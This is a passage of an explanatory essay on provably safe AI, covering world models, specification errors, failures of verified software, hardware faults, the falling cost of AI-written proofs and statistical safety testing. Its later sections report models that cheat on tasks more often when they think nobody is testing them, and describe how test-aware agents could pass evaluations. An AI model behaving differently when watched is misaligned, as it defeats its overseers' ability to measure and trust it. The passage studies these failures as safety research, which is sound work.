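The model would also need data about its starting point. A map of one millionth of a human brain, which Google researchers completed in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty.

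A proof may not need a precise prediction, though. Consider a weight on a spring, with k as the spring's stiffness and E as the total energy. If x is the distance from the resting position, the energy stored in the spring is ½kx<sup>2</sup>. This can't exceed E, so

x ≤ √(2E/k).

With 2 joules of energy and a spring stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 0.2 metres from rest. Nobody has to know where it started or how fast it was moving, only how much energy it has. The bound still holds with friction, because friction only removes energy. The argument fails if somebody pushes the weight, so a sound model must rule out pushes or limit the energy they can add.

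Supporters mainly answer the demand for a complete simulation by saying that an overapproximation, a model that covers everything the real system could do, is enough. Engineers can show that a motor stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. The hard part is showing that the model leaves nothing out. A table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind learned to play in a simulator that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This worked well enough for the robot to beat many people, but nobody proved a limit on the simulator's error, so the simulator wasn't shown to be an overapproximation.

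Some supporters apply the idea to viruses. To infect somebody, a virus must get into human cells. A computer could check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating the whole body. If no interaction could let the virus in, it can't infect people. The check would also reject some harmless viruses and useful gene therapies.

This would require far less calculation than simulating a body, but it is still well beyond current biology. The model would have to cover variation between people and viral proteins that work only in combination. It would also have to cover later mutations, or the guarantee would apply only to the original virus. Even then, the guarantee would not show that the DNA is safe, because DNA can also encode a toxin or a virus that attacks crops.

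### What a DNA synthesis machine could prove

The argument about biology depends heavily on what the specification requires. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI should not produce biological designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that biologists can't yet identify about 40% of the RNA in people.

Supporters object that critics have attacked the most ambitious version of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which they regard as one of the easier tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware could instead check for a digital signature from an organisation that has approved the design. The possible guarantees differ greatly:

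| The machine makes DNA only if | A proof has to model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe for humans | The human body and every use of the DNA | Very little, but nobody can build the model |
| It can't produce anything that enters human cells | Proteins and the surfaces of human cells | Toxins, crop diseases, or harmful mutations outside the model |
| It matches nothing on a list of pathogens | The machine and its matching rule | A dangerous design that isn't on the list |
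| An approved organisation has signed the design | The machine and the signature system | The organisation approves a dangerous design |

Engineers could probably prove the matching rule correct with existing methods, because the program only compares sequences of letters. They would not need a model of the human body. Proving that the whole machine obeys the program would be harder, but it would still be an engineering problem rather than a medical one.

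However, the narrower guarantee doesn't cover Tegmark and Omohundro's own example, in which terrorists use AI to design a new virus, because a new virus might not match anything on the list. Requiring a signature would stop the machine from making it without permission, but experts would still have to judge whether the design was dangerous, and their judgement would not be a proof.

The critics are therefore right that "safe for humans" is out of reach for now, but machines could still prove something useful without it, as the supporters argue. A machine that wouldn't make smallpox would remove a serious danger, though it wouldn't justify the claim that provable infrastructure could stop the attack in the example at every stage.

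Small probabilities of failure are also less reassuring when somebody is trying to cause harm. If a machine wrongly accepted 1% of dangerous designs, somebody who submitted 100 of them could expect about one to get through. Critics therefore doubt that a modest probabilistic guarantee would be enough for the most serious threats.

### When caution rules everything out

A modeller can protect a proof against surprises by allowing for more of them, but this also reduces the number of plans that pass. Suppose the tank has no roof. Its sensor shows 60 units and may be wrong by 1, and its drain removes between 2 and 3 units at each step. If the model allows up to r units of rain per step, a dose of 5 could raise the level by as much as 3 + r. The longest plans that are sure to stay at or below 95 are then:

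| Heaviest rain allowed, per step | Adding 5 units at each step | Adding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 steps | No limit |
| 1.5 | 7 steps | No limit |
| 4 | 4 steps | 17 steps |
| 10 | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| 40 | None | None |

When the model allows 40 units of rain, it can't guarantee even one safe step with the pump off. The model may be sound, but it is useless for choosing a plan. To get a useful answer, somebody has to give evidence that such heavy rain won't happen, and the proof then depends on that evidence.

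Engineers can also change the world to suit the model. A roof, for example, would let them leave rain out of the model, except for the chance of a leak. Similarly, railways use fences because a train is much easier to protect from collisions on a closed track than on a busy street. This works well for equipment that people build and control, but not for a system that has to operate in surroundings its engineers can't change.

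Software provides a harder test. As described earlier, an agent might send only valid requests to another company's database and still trigger an unknown bug there. Three kinds of model are possible:

- If the model assumes that the database works correctly, the proof is easy but misses the bug.
- If the model allows any request to cause any fault, the agent can't safely send anything.
- If the model includes the database's full code, the verifier could in principle find the bug, but an agent on the internet may deal with thousands of programs whose code it can't see.

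One solution is for the agent's developers to prove that it sends only requests of an agreed form, and for the database's developers to prove that no such request can cause a fault. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to rebuild infrastructure with verified components fits this approach. This approach offers little help while most databases remain unverified, and it has no equivalent in biology, because nobody can rewrite the human body to withstand every possible virus.

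Persuasion may be the hardest case. Under a cautious enough model of human behaviour, any message from a superhuman AI could convince a person to do anything, so no message could be proved safe. A less cautious model would need evidence about which messages people can resist, and nobody has such evidence for an AI much more persuasive than any human. Misinformation is also difficult, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

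Some supporters accept these limits. They would concentrate on well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, and don't expect to prove chatbots safe. Critics complain that the argument for requiring proofs is then based on the dangers of general AI, while the argument that proofs are feasible is based on much narrower systems. The complaint is fair when one person makes both arguments about the same AI. It is weaker against someone who wants to protect a power grid from AI and doesn't claim to have solved the rest of the problem.

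### Mistakes in the specification

Even when the model is right, a specification can require the wrong thing. Programmers have published many proofs of "leftpad", a tiny program that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a chosen length. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses an argument that most, if not all, of these proven programs have bugs.

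A computer can store "é" as one symbol or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. A program that counts stored symbols would treat the second version as two characters, so the padded text would look one character too short. The program could provably produce the right number of symbols and still fail to line up the text.

A powerful AI may make such mistakes more dangerous by searching for ways to exploit them. Suppose the tank's specification requires that the *sensor reading* never pass 95. If the controller doesn't tamper with the sensor, this is almost the same as limiting the water level. But for an AI designed to deliver as much water as possible, the easiest solution might be to make the sensor read too low. Dalrymple and colleagues link this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They conclude that specifications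 for strong optimisers may have to be highly accurate.

The same problem affects the idea of encoding existing engineering rules in a proof assistant. Bridges designed by the rules very rarely fall down, but their designers also wanted them to stay up. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse might find a design that satisfied every written rule. A proof that the bridge follows the rules would therefore protect much less against a malicious designer than against a careless one.

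### Where verified systems have failed

Failures of verified software show how much these gaps matter in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers reviewed the code, tested it with unusual inputs and simulated faults, and found 16 bugs:

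| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk or users | 11 | One lost message could stop users from ever seeing an update |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The system could carry out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

One of the systems, Chapar, had a bug because its algorithm assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once, but the program used a method of communication that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose Alice stores the word "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads the request and stores "Reply". The network then delivers Alice's first message again, and one of the servers changes "Request" back to "NA". Carol, who uses that server, can now see Bob's reply but not the request it answers.

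A user of another system, Verdi, could hide an extra command inside an ordinary request, which made later requests return the wrong data. The proof covered how the program handled commands, but not the code that turned incoming text into commands.

The results also support verification. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar result from 2011, when researchers testing CompCert, a partly verified compiler, found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

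All 16 bugs were in parts that typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16. Three research prototypes are too few to give a general failure rate, but the study suggests that it is sensible for developers to prove the complicated core correct and concentrate their testing on its connections to everything else.

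Specifications need testing too. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, warns that specifications may guarantee too little or too much. One that allows a bank to carry out the same payment twice guarantees too little, because a program could satisfy it and still empty somebody's account.

Flaws in verification tools can also spread from one project to another. Openwall (2026) compares the flaw in Lean's kernel to a software supply-chain attack. A project could import a malicious package and accept a false theorem from it, even if the project's own developers had done nothing wrong.

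### Faults below the software

Programs run on physical chips, which don't always behave like the idealised computer that a proof assumes. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same cells can change the contents of nearby cells. Attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to get round security protections without exploiting a bug in the software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware.

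In the tank example, one changed bit might be enough to cause a failure. The limit of 95 is 1011111 in binary, and changing the single 0 to a 1 gives 1111111, which is 127. A gatekeeper that read the altered number would make every comparison correctly and still approve plans that took the level far above the real limit.

Memory with error correction can repair a single changed digit, and a more detailed proof can allow for such faults, but it has to assume a limit on how many digits can change at once. Without that limit, faults could turn the whole program into a different one, and no software could be safe.

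Computers can also reveal secrets without producing a wrong answer. Suppose a program provably admits only people who enter the correct eight-letter password. It compares the letters from left to right and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who can measure the delay learns when the first letter is right, then the second, and so on, and needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to about 209 billion. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel. The program still meets its specification, which covers its answers but not how long it takes to give them.

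Engineers can add timing to the specification and require every comparison to take equally long. They would then have to consider the chip's power use, heat and radio signals. Each new requirement closes a known route for leaking information, but checking the known routes cannot prove that there are no others.

### Whether the proof describes this machine

A customer with a perfect proof about the design of a DNA synthesis machine would still need to know that the machine in the laboratory matched that design. The machine might contain a faulty part, or someone at the factory might have added a hidden way to disable the checks. Confirming every detail could mean taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors access to its full design might help an attacker.

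The problem is worse for a system used over the internet. A company could publish a valid proof about one chatbot while running another. Customers would see only the answers, and the two chatbots might give identical ones until safety was at stake.

Cryptography can help a customer check that the company is running the program described in the proof. A secure chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement identifying the program it is running. The customer could check the signature and compare that program with the one in the proof. They would then be trusting the chip and its maker, rather than the company's word, about which program is running. Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the proofs down to simple sensors, memory devices and processors, with a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. Someone would still have to establish that the factory built those parts as designed.

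Dalrymple and colleagues compare the benefits of low-trust verification to those of nuclear treaties, which let countries check one another's activities. Such treaties rely on inspections as well as agreed rules, and inspections of AI hardware would probably have to use samples. If 1% of 10,000 chips had been altered, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an attacker had altered a single chip, their chance of finding it would be 3%.

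## What proofs cost and who would accept the cost

If proofs were required, somebody would have to write each one, and designers might have to give up useful abilities to make a proof possible. Since 2025, AI has made proofs about ordinary software far easier to write, but it has done much less to reduce the loss of abilities.

### 20 years of work for 8,700 lines

The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, controls which programs can use a computer's memory and other hardware. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If a person-year costs £100,000, each line of code cost about £230 to verify. At that rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take 2,300 person-years and cost £230 million.

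Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a partly verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Few programmers have the training to write such proofs. Even Dafny, which automates much of the work, often needs a person to supply hints such as a loop's invariant. A later change to the program can also break its proof, which somebody must then pay to repair.

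At these prices, a law requiring proofs for every powerful program would have amounted to a ban on most of them.

### Mistakes that cost very little

Language models make many mistakes, but a wrong proof does little harm if a sound checker rejects it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If each attempt at a proof costs £2 and succeeds 5% of the time, a model needs 20 attempts on average, which cost £40. The total would be £1,040 if an expert paid £50 an hour had to spend an hour judging each attempt.

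In 2025, Tegmark's team tested AI on *vericoding*, writing both a program and its proof. AI did far better in Dafny than in Lean, probably partly because Dafny's tools find more of the proof automatically.

In a later experiment on 423 of the Lean tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 95%, compared with the earlier figure of 27%. It could search Lean's library of mathematics and was allowed up to 50 model calls. Without extended reasoning, the leading American models scored about the same as before. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from letting models reason, look things up and try again after the checker rejected a proof.

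AI has also sped up a larger project. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that could use the same piece of data in conflicting ways. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI, it was expected to take five or six months, so AI made the work four or five times faster. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies.

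### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much bigger project, in which the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to verify existing open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an *entry point*, a short program that passes the input to the library. The method had four steps:

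1. Compile the entry point and the library into a program for RISC-V, a family of chips with fairly simple instructions.
2. State the test's expected result as a theorem. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).
3. Have Claude write a proof.
4. Have the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq check it.

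EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude took a few weeks to prove that 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries do not crash.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, but that isn't necessary if the checker is sound.

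Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. The repairs are a substantial benefit even to someone who doesn't care about proofs. However, a proof about a repaired library doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old version.

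The project avoided the hardest part of writing a specification, because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library. But the theorem covers little else, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could still satisfy it.

The proofs also depend on a model of the computer in which each program does one thing at a time, contains all its code in a single file, and has a fixed amount of memory. Real programs often run several tasks at once or load extra code when they start, and these are common sources of bugs. The model leaves out hardware faults too. Claude could not prove every theorem it attempted, so the 239 successes don't show how often the method works. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved programs along with many of the proofs, and has invited others to check the work.

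Most laptops and servers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V chips. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering everything a Linux program does on a modelled x86 chip. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. As in Anthropic's project, the proof concerns the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The restriction to RISC-V may therefore be temporary, though the x86 proof covers only one program.

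### Verifying Signal

Google DeepMind chose a more demanding property. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the instructions the processor carries out. The requirements included these:

- *Confidentiality.* Nobody but the two users can read their messages.
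- *Forward secrecy.* Somebody who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security.* After such a theft, the conversation can become secure again.

The protections depend on assumptions about the underlying cryptography, for example that nobody can undo certain calculations in a reasonable time. The agents proved that the protections hold against attackers with ordinary computers. For attackers with quantum computers, they proved only that the opening exchange between two users stays secret, using a *symbolic* model, which treats encryption as a box that nobody can open without the key.

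The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), though Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary gives "over three million". The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security requirements and describe how the processor behaves.

The agents verified a small program built with Signal's code for conversations between two people, not the whole app. They also left out key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages even though the proof was correct.

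As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each version violated a security requirement. This is useful evidence about the specification, because a badly written one might have allowed the bugs. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

### How the prices compare

| Project | Subject | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
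| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Move's borrow checker | The rules of a checking program | 39,000 | 27 working days |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points | About 180 million | A few weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Signal | About 6.5 million | Four weeks |

The times are not directly comparable. "20 person-years" counts everybody's work, while "four weeks" leaves out the size of the team, the computing bill and the years spent building the AI. The proofs also cover different properties. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than not crashing. Still, four weeks is far less time than such work used to take.

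AI now appears to be helping to write proofs about ordinary software soon enough to matter, contrary to what some critics of guaranteed safe AI had predicted for formal methods. The critics may still be right about world models. None of these projects had to model a virus in a human body or a city's response to a rumour, and none proved anything about the behaviour of an AI agent.

Demand for verification is also rising. Ammann gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which by itself rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job that would have taken people 2 to 17 weeks. Verifying the result by hand at seL4's rate would take about 37 person-years. If AI writes code faster than it can prove the code correct, the share of software with a proof could fall even as proofs take less work.

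### The part people still have to read

Someone who reads 100 lines an hour could read DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines in 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. Reading the whole proof would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Cutting decades to weeks is a major improvement, but six weeks is still a long time to check definitions in which one wrong word could make the theorem useless.

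Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if people think experts are still needed, but the examples support their argument. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of repairs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run still doesn't show whether the code is correct. If the AI writes the description, the requirements and the proof, it could make the same mistake in all three.

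Developers can test whether a formal description is accurate only when they have something to compare it with. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the language Python. It also proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof couldn't show that the description was accurate, so both interpreters ran more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95%, and the roughly 850 differences turned out to be known special cases. Developers couldn't run a similar test on a formal description of "the AI never deceives anyone", because there is no existing system to compare it with.

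### Abilities that a proof can rule out

When DeepMind verified Signal's code, the app kept working exactly as before, so the only burden was the work of producing the proof. For many AI systems, however, making proofs easier to produce would not be enough, because the most capable version may have no proof that anyone can find. Developers would then have to use a weaker version, as with image classifiers that lose accuracy when engineers train them to be verifiable.

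Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for generally capable AI. He doubts that explicitly written programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best. He would happily use them where they do, but people would go on using neural networks for everything else and would still have to deal with the risks.

A verified system's lower performance may cost more than its proof. Suppose a water company can run its pumps with a neural network or a verified controller. The verified controller uses £4 million more electricity each year, and its proof costs £1 million a year to maintain, but it lowers the yearly chance of a £1 billion flood from 1% to 0.1%. If the flood happened, the company would go bankrupt after paying £200 million, and its customers and the state would bear the rest of the damage.

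| Yearly effect of choosing the verified controller | For society as a whole | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flood damage avoided | £9 million | £1.8 million |
| Extra electricity | −£4 million | −£4 million |
| Cost of the proof | −£1 million | −£1 million |
| Total | £4 million | −£3.2 million |
| Total if the proof were free | £5 million | −£2.2 million |

Society would benefit from the verified controller, but the company would choose the network, even if the proof cost nothing. A regulator could change the company's decision by requiring it to insure against the whole £1 billion, if insurers charged less for the safer controller. AI developers also have foreign competitors, who may not face the same rule. If only one country required proofs, it could lose business to them without making the most dangerous systems safer.

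People already refuse to use AI for some important work because they can't trust it. In her 2026 plan, Ammann counts these missed opportunities as a loss, alongside security failures. If a grid operator may not use an unverified network at all, the alternative to a verified AI is the old control system, which may be worse than both the verified and the unverified AI. A proof would then let the operator use AI where it otherwise couldn't. Ammann mentions balancing power grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, where she expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

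This is a good answer for industries that already demand strong evidence of safety, but it doesn't help with chatbots or coding assistants, which more than a billion people use without any proof that they are safe.

### One loop from a tool to an agent

Some people hope to avoid dangerous agents by building only tools, which answer questions or carry out a fixed calculation. Hatfield-Dodds calls this proposal unstable. Once a capable tool is available, somebody can ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A few lines of code are then enough to turn the tool into an agent:

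*Read the sensors. Ask the tool for the best action. Carry it out. Repeat.*

For the water tank, the tool might recommend a single dose, and running it in a loop would make it a controller. Proving that each recommendation was best by some measure would not make the loop safe, because the measure might not include flooding.

Whether someone could turn a verified tool into a dangerous agent by running it in a loop depends on what the tool can do. A compression program can only compress files, so running it in a loop wouldn't make it dangerous. The risk is much greater with a tool that can plan almost anything. It also applies to Tegmark's proposal to have neural networks discover algorithms and then turn the discoveries into verified code, because the networks would still exist and their owners could run them as agents.

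A gatekeeper inside the loop could check each action before the robot carries it out. But whoever writes the loop can leave the gatekeeper out, so supporters need either secure hardware or a law that people obey.

### A bet on a demonstration

People have argued for years about whether provably safe AI is feasible, without a decisive example. One critic, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the approach "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. He had bet against it, but said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose the bet.

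Another sceptic asked what share of economically valuable work powerful AI could still do if developers limited it to tasks where they can prove that an answer is both correct and unique. No supporter has given a convincing figure. The share is probably small today, since most work involves people, judgement or requirements that nobody has written down. It might grow as engineers write more specifications.

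Supporters reply that the approach is promising enough to deserve serious investment, especially as AI may soon help people build better world models as well as proofs. They don't claim that it is certain to succeed or that it would solve every risk from AI. Their argument is a reasonable case for funding research, but it doesn't meet the critic's demand, because a promising approach can still fail.

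The 2026 projects don't demonstrate guaranteed safe AI either. They show that AI can write very large proofs, and the critic never objected to using formal tools to improve existing practice. A demonstration would need a capable AI whose actions must pass a verifier, a world model that someone has shown to be sound, and a task useful enough that people would otherwise give it to an unverified system.

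### ARIA changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in industry under mathematical guarantees. One part of the programme would develop the modelling and proof tools. Another would pay a team to train specialised AI to use them.

By November 2025, applications for the second part were about to close. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, because the trend across four or five general-purpose models showed them catching up so fast. As he recalled in an interview with ARIA, the agency's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive, which freed the £18 million for the tools.

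This decision looks sound in hindsight. Within a year, general-purpose models and the agents that companies built from them were writing millions of lines of proof. A separate model might have taken most of the programme's remaining time to train and been out of date by the time it was finished.

Dalrymple first focused the work on tools for control systems in physical equipment, then extended it to software, computer chips and groups of AI agents. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's problems, because it is harder for a model to cheat on a proof than on a set of tests.

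Ammann's plan describes a database designed to let many AI agents explore different proofs at the same time. An agent could add a statement only with a proof, and the database would check each new statement without rechecking everything else. It would also keep a record of failed attempts.

The plan also relies on *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a controller keeps the tank's level near 60 units. Let x be the difference between the level and 60, and suppose each step leaves at most nine-tenths of that difference. Define V(x) = x<sup>2</sup>. After a step, V is at most 0.81x<sup>2</sup>, so it never rises. A tank that starts between 50 and 70 therefore stays in that range. V is a certificate of a kind called a *Lyapunov function*.

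V is easy to guess for the tank, but not for a power grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann would have an AI train a second network to calculate V. A verifier would then have to confirm that V never rises from any state in the permitted range. This may be easier than finding V, but it still requires verifying neural networks. The certificates in the 2026 competition covered systems with at most six variables, far fewer than a national grid has.

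One type of specification in the plan would help with systems that have no safe way to stop. It limits the chance of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. If a power grid has a 2% chance of a blackout without the AI, the AI's actions might have to keep the chance at or below 2%. The verifier would then need a good model of what happens both with and without the AI.

### Users who don't need a treaty

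Proofs were becoming cheaper, but in May 2026 Ammann judged that an international agreement requiring people to use them had become less likely. The programme turned first to cybersecurity, where verified software can help whoever installs it even if nobody else installs it.

Dalrymple suggests a verified firewall for critical infrastructure, much of which now sends signals over the internet instead of along its own wires. The firewall could protect these connections without changing what the equipment does, so the operator would pay for the proof and give up little or nothing else. The operator would also have its own reason to pay, since it would suffer from an attack. Engineers can try a new firewall and improve it within weeks, whereas a new control system for a grid could take years to introduce.

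But a firewall protects a water system only from attacks that come through the network. If the operator gives an AI control of the pumps, the AI is already behind the firewall.

Wider use would depend on people who had no part in writing the proof. A regulator would need to know that the proof describes the system in use. The people the system affects need a say in the specification, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A water company and the families living below its tank might choose very different limits, and a proof assistant can't determine which is right. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, is funding research on how such groups could reach a decision.

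## Guarantees weaker than a proof

A developer who can't prove a system safe may still be able to give a regulator other evidence of its safety. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, developers of risky systems should supply evidence "adequate to justify high confidence" that the systems are safe. Test results, a bound on the risk or a well-supported argument might sometimes be enough.

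### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much assurance they would provide:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative assurance |
| 1 | Runs whatever tests somebody thought of |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more situations |
| 4 | Attacks the system automatically, adjusting each input to the last response |
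| 5 | Does the same while also watching the system's internal states |
| 6 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Does the same, starting where trouble seems most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is 0 if there is a full proof |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read |

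Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, and also allows an estimated risk limit that becomes accurate with more computation. Martinez Sune, who defends the approach, would accept a procedure that calculates such a limit if its rate of convergence is known.

That speed matters a great deal because a language model can receive so many different texts that a search that would eventually cover them all offers little assurance within anyone's lifetime. A level 8 verifier would at least report that it had covered almost none of them.

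### Three million trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million needs enough trials that a system failing exactly once in a million would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999999<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 ≈ 2,995,731.

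That is about 3 million trials without a failure. With one failure, the developer would need about 4.7 million. A self-driving car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without help, so such a record supports the claim of a lower failure rate with only 63% confidence.

The trials must also be independent. If a developer makes 3 million tests by rewording 1,000 questions, the tests may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials, which would support a limit of only about 3 in 1,000. The developer must also allow for every attempt to pass. If it tests 20 versions of a system, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in a million, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. Statistical Gödel machines account for repeated attempts by dividing a fixed risk among all their tests.

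Even a valid claim may not be strong enough. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million would fail 1,000 times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion trials.

### When the tests stop resembling real use

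The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions only in reply to one odd type of request, which makes up one in 10 million of the test requests. It has a 74% chance of passing 3 million trials. If users discover and share the trick, one request in 1,000 might be of that type, and the failure rate would be 1,000 times the limit the developer claimed.

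The same arithmetic applies to an agent that recognises tests. Suppose it misbehaves once in 1,000 actions when it believes that nobody is testing it, and never otherwise. If it fails to recognise one test in 10,000, it will fail about one test in 10 million and will probably pass. More tests of the same kind would help very little, and not at all if it recognised every test.

Current models sometimes behave differently when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 faced a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, with rates of 57% and 53%.

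Models can also behave less safely in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being tested had no significant effect, but telling them what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. Although the models were safer in practice, a developer still couldn't use the test results to estimate the real failure rate.

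Developers could keep the agent from treating tests differently by checking a random sample of its real actions, since the tests would then be its ordinary work. But any failure would also be real, so the method is unsuitable where a failure could cause irreversible harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. These methods miss different failures, so together they give better evidence than any one alone, but they don't produce a single number that a regulator could rely on.

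### A committee of theories

A gatekeeper could instead estimate the risk of each action before allowing it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this when nobody knows which world model is correct, which is to use the highest risk estimate from any model that is still plausible. A majority vote among the models could miss a danger that only the correct one predicts. Using the highest estimate from any model at all would be safe, but somebody can always invent a model in which every action leads to disaster.

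Suppose the tank's gatekeeper has three theories, which it has weighed by how well they explain its past observations:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the proposed plan causes a flood |
|---|---|---|
| The roof is sound | 90% | 0.01% |
| The roof leaks | 9% | 2% |
| The roof has gone | 1% | 60% |

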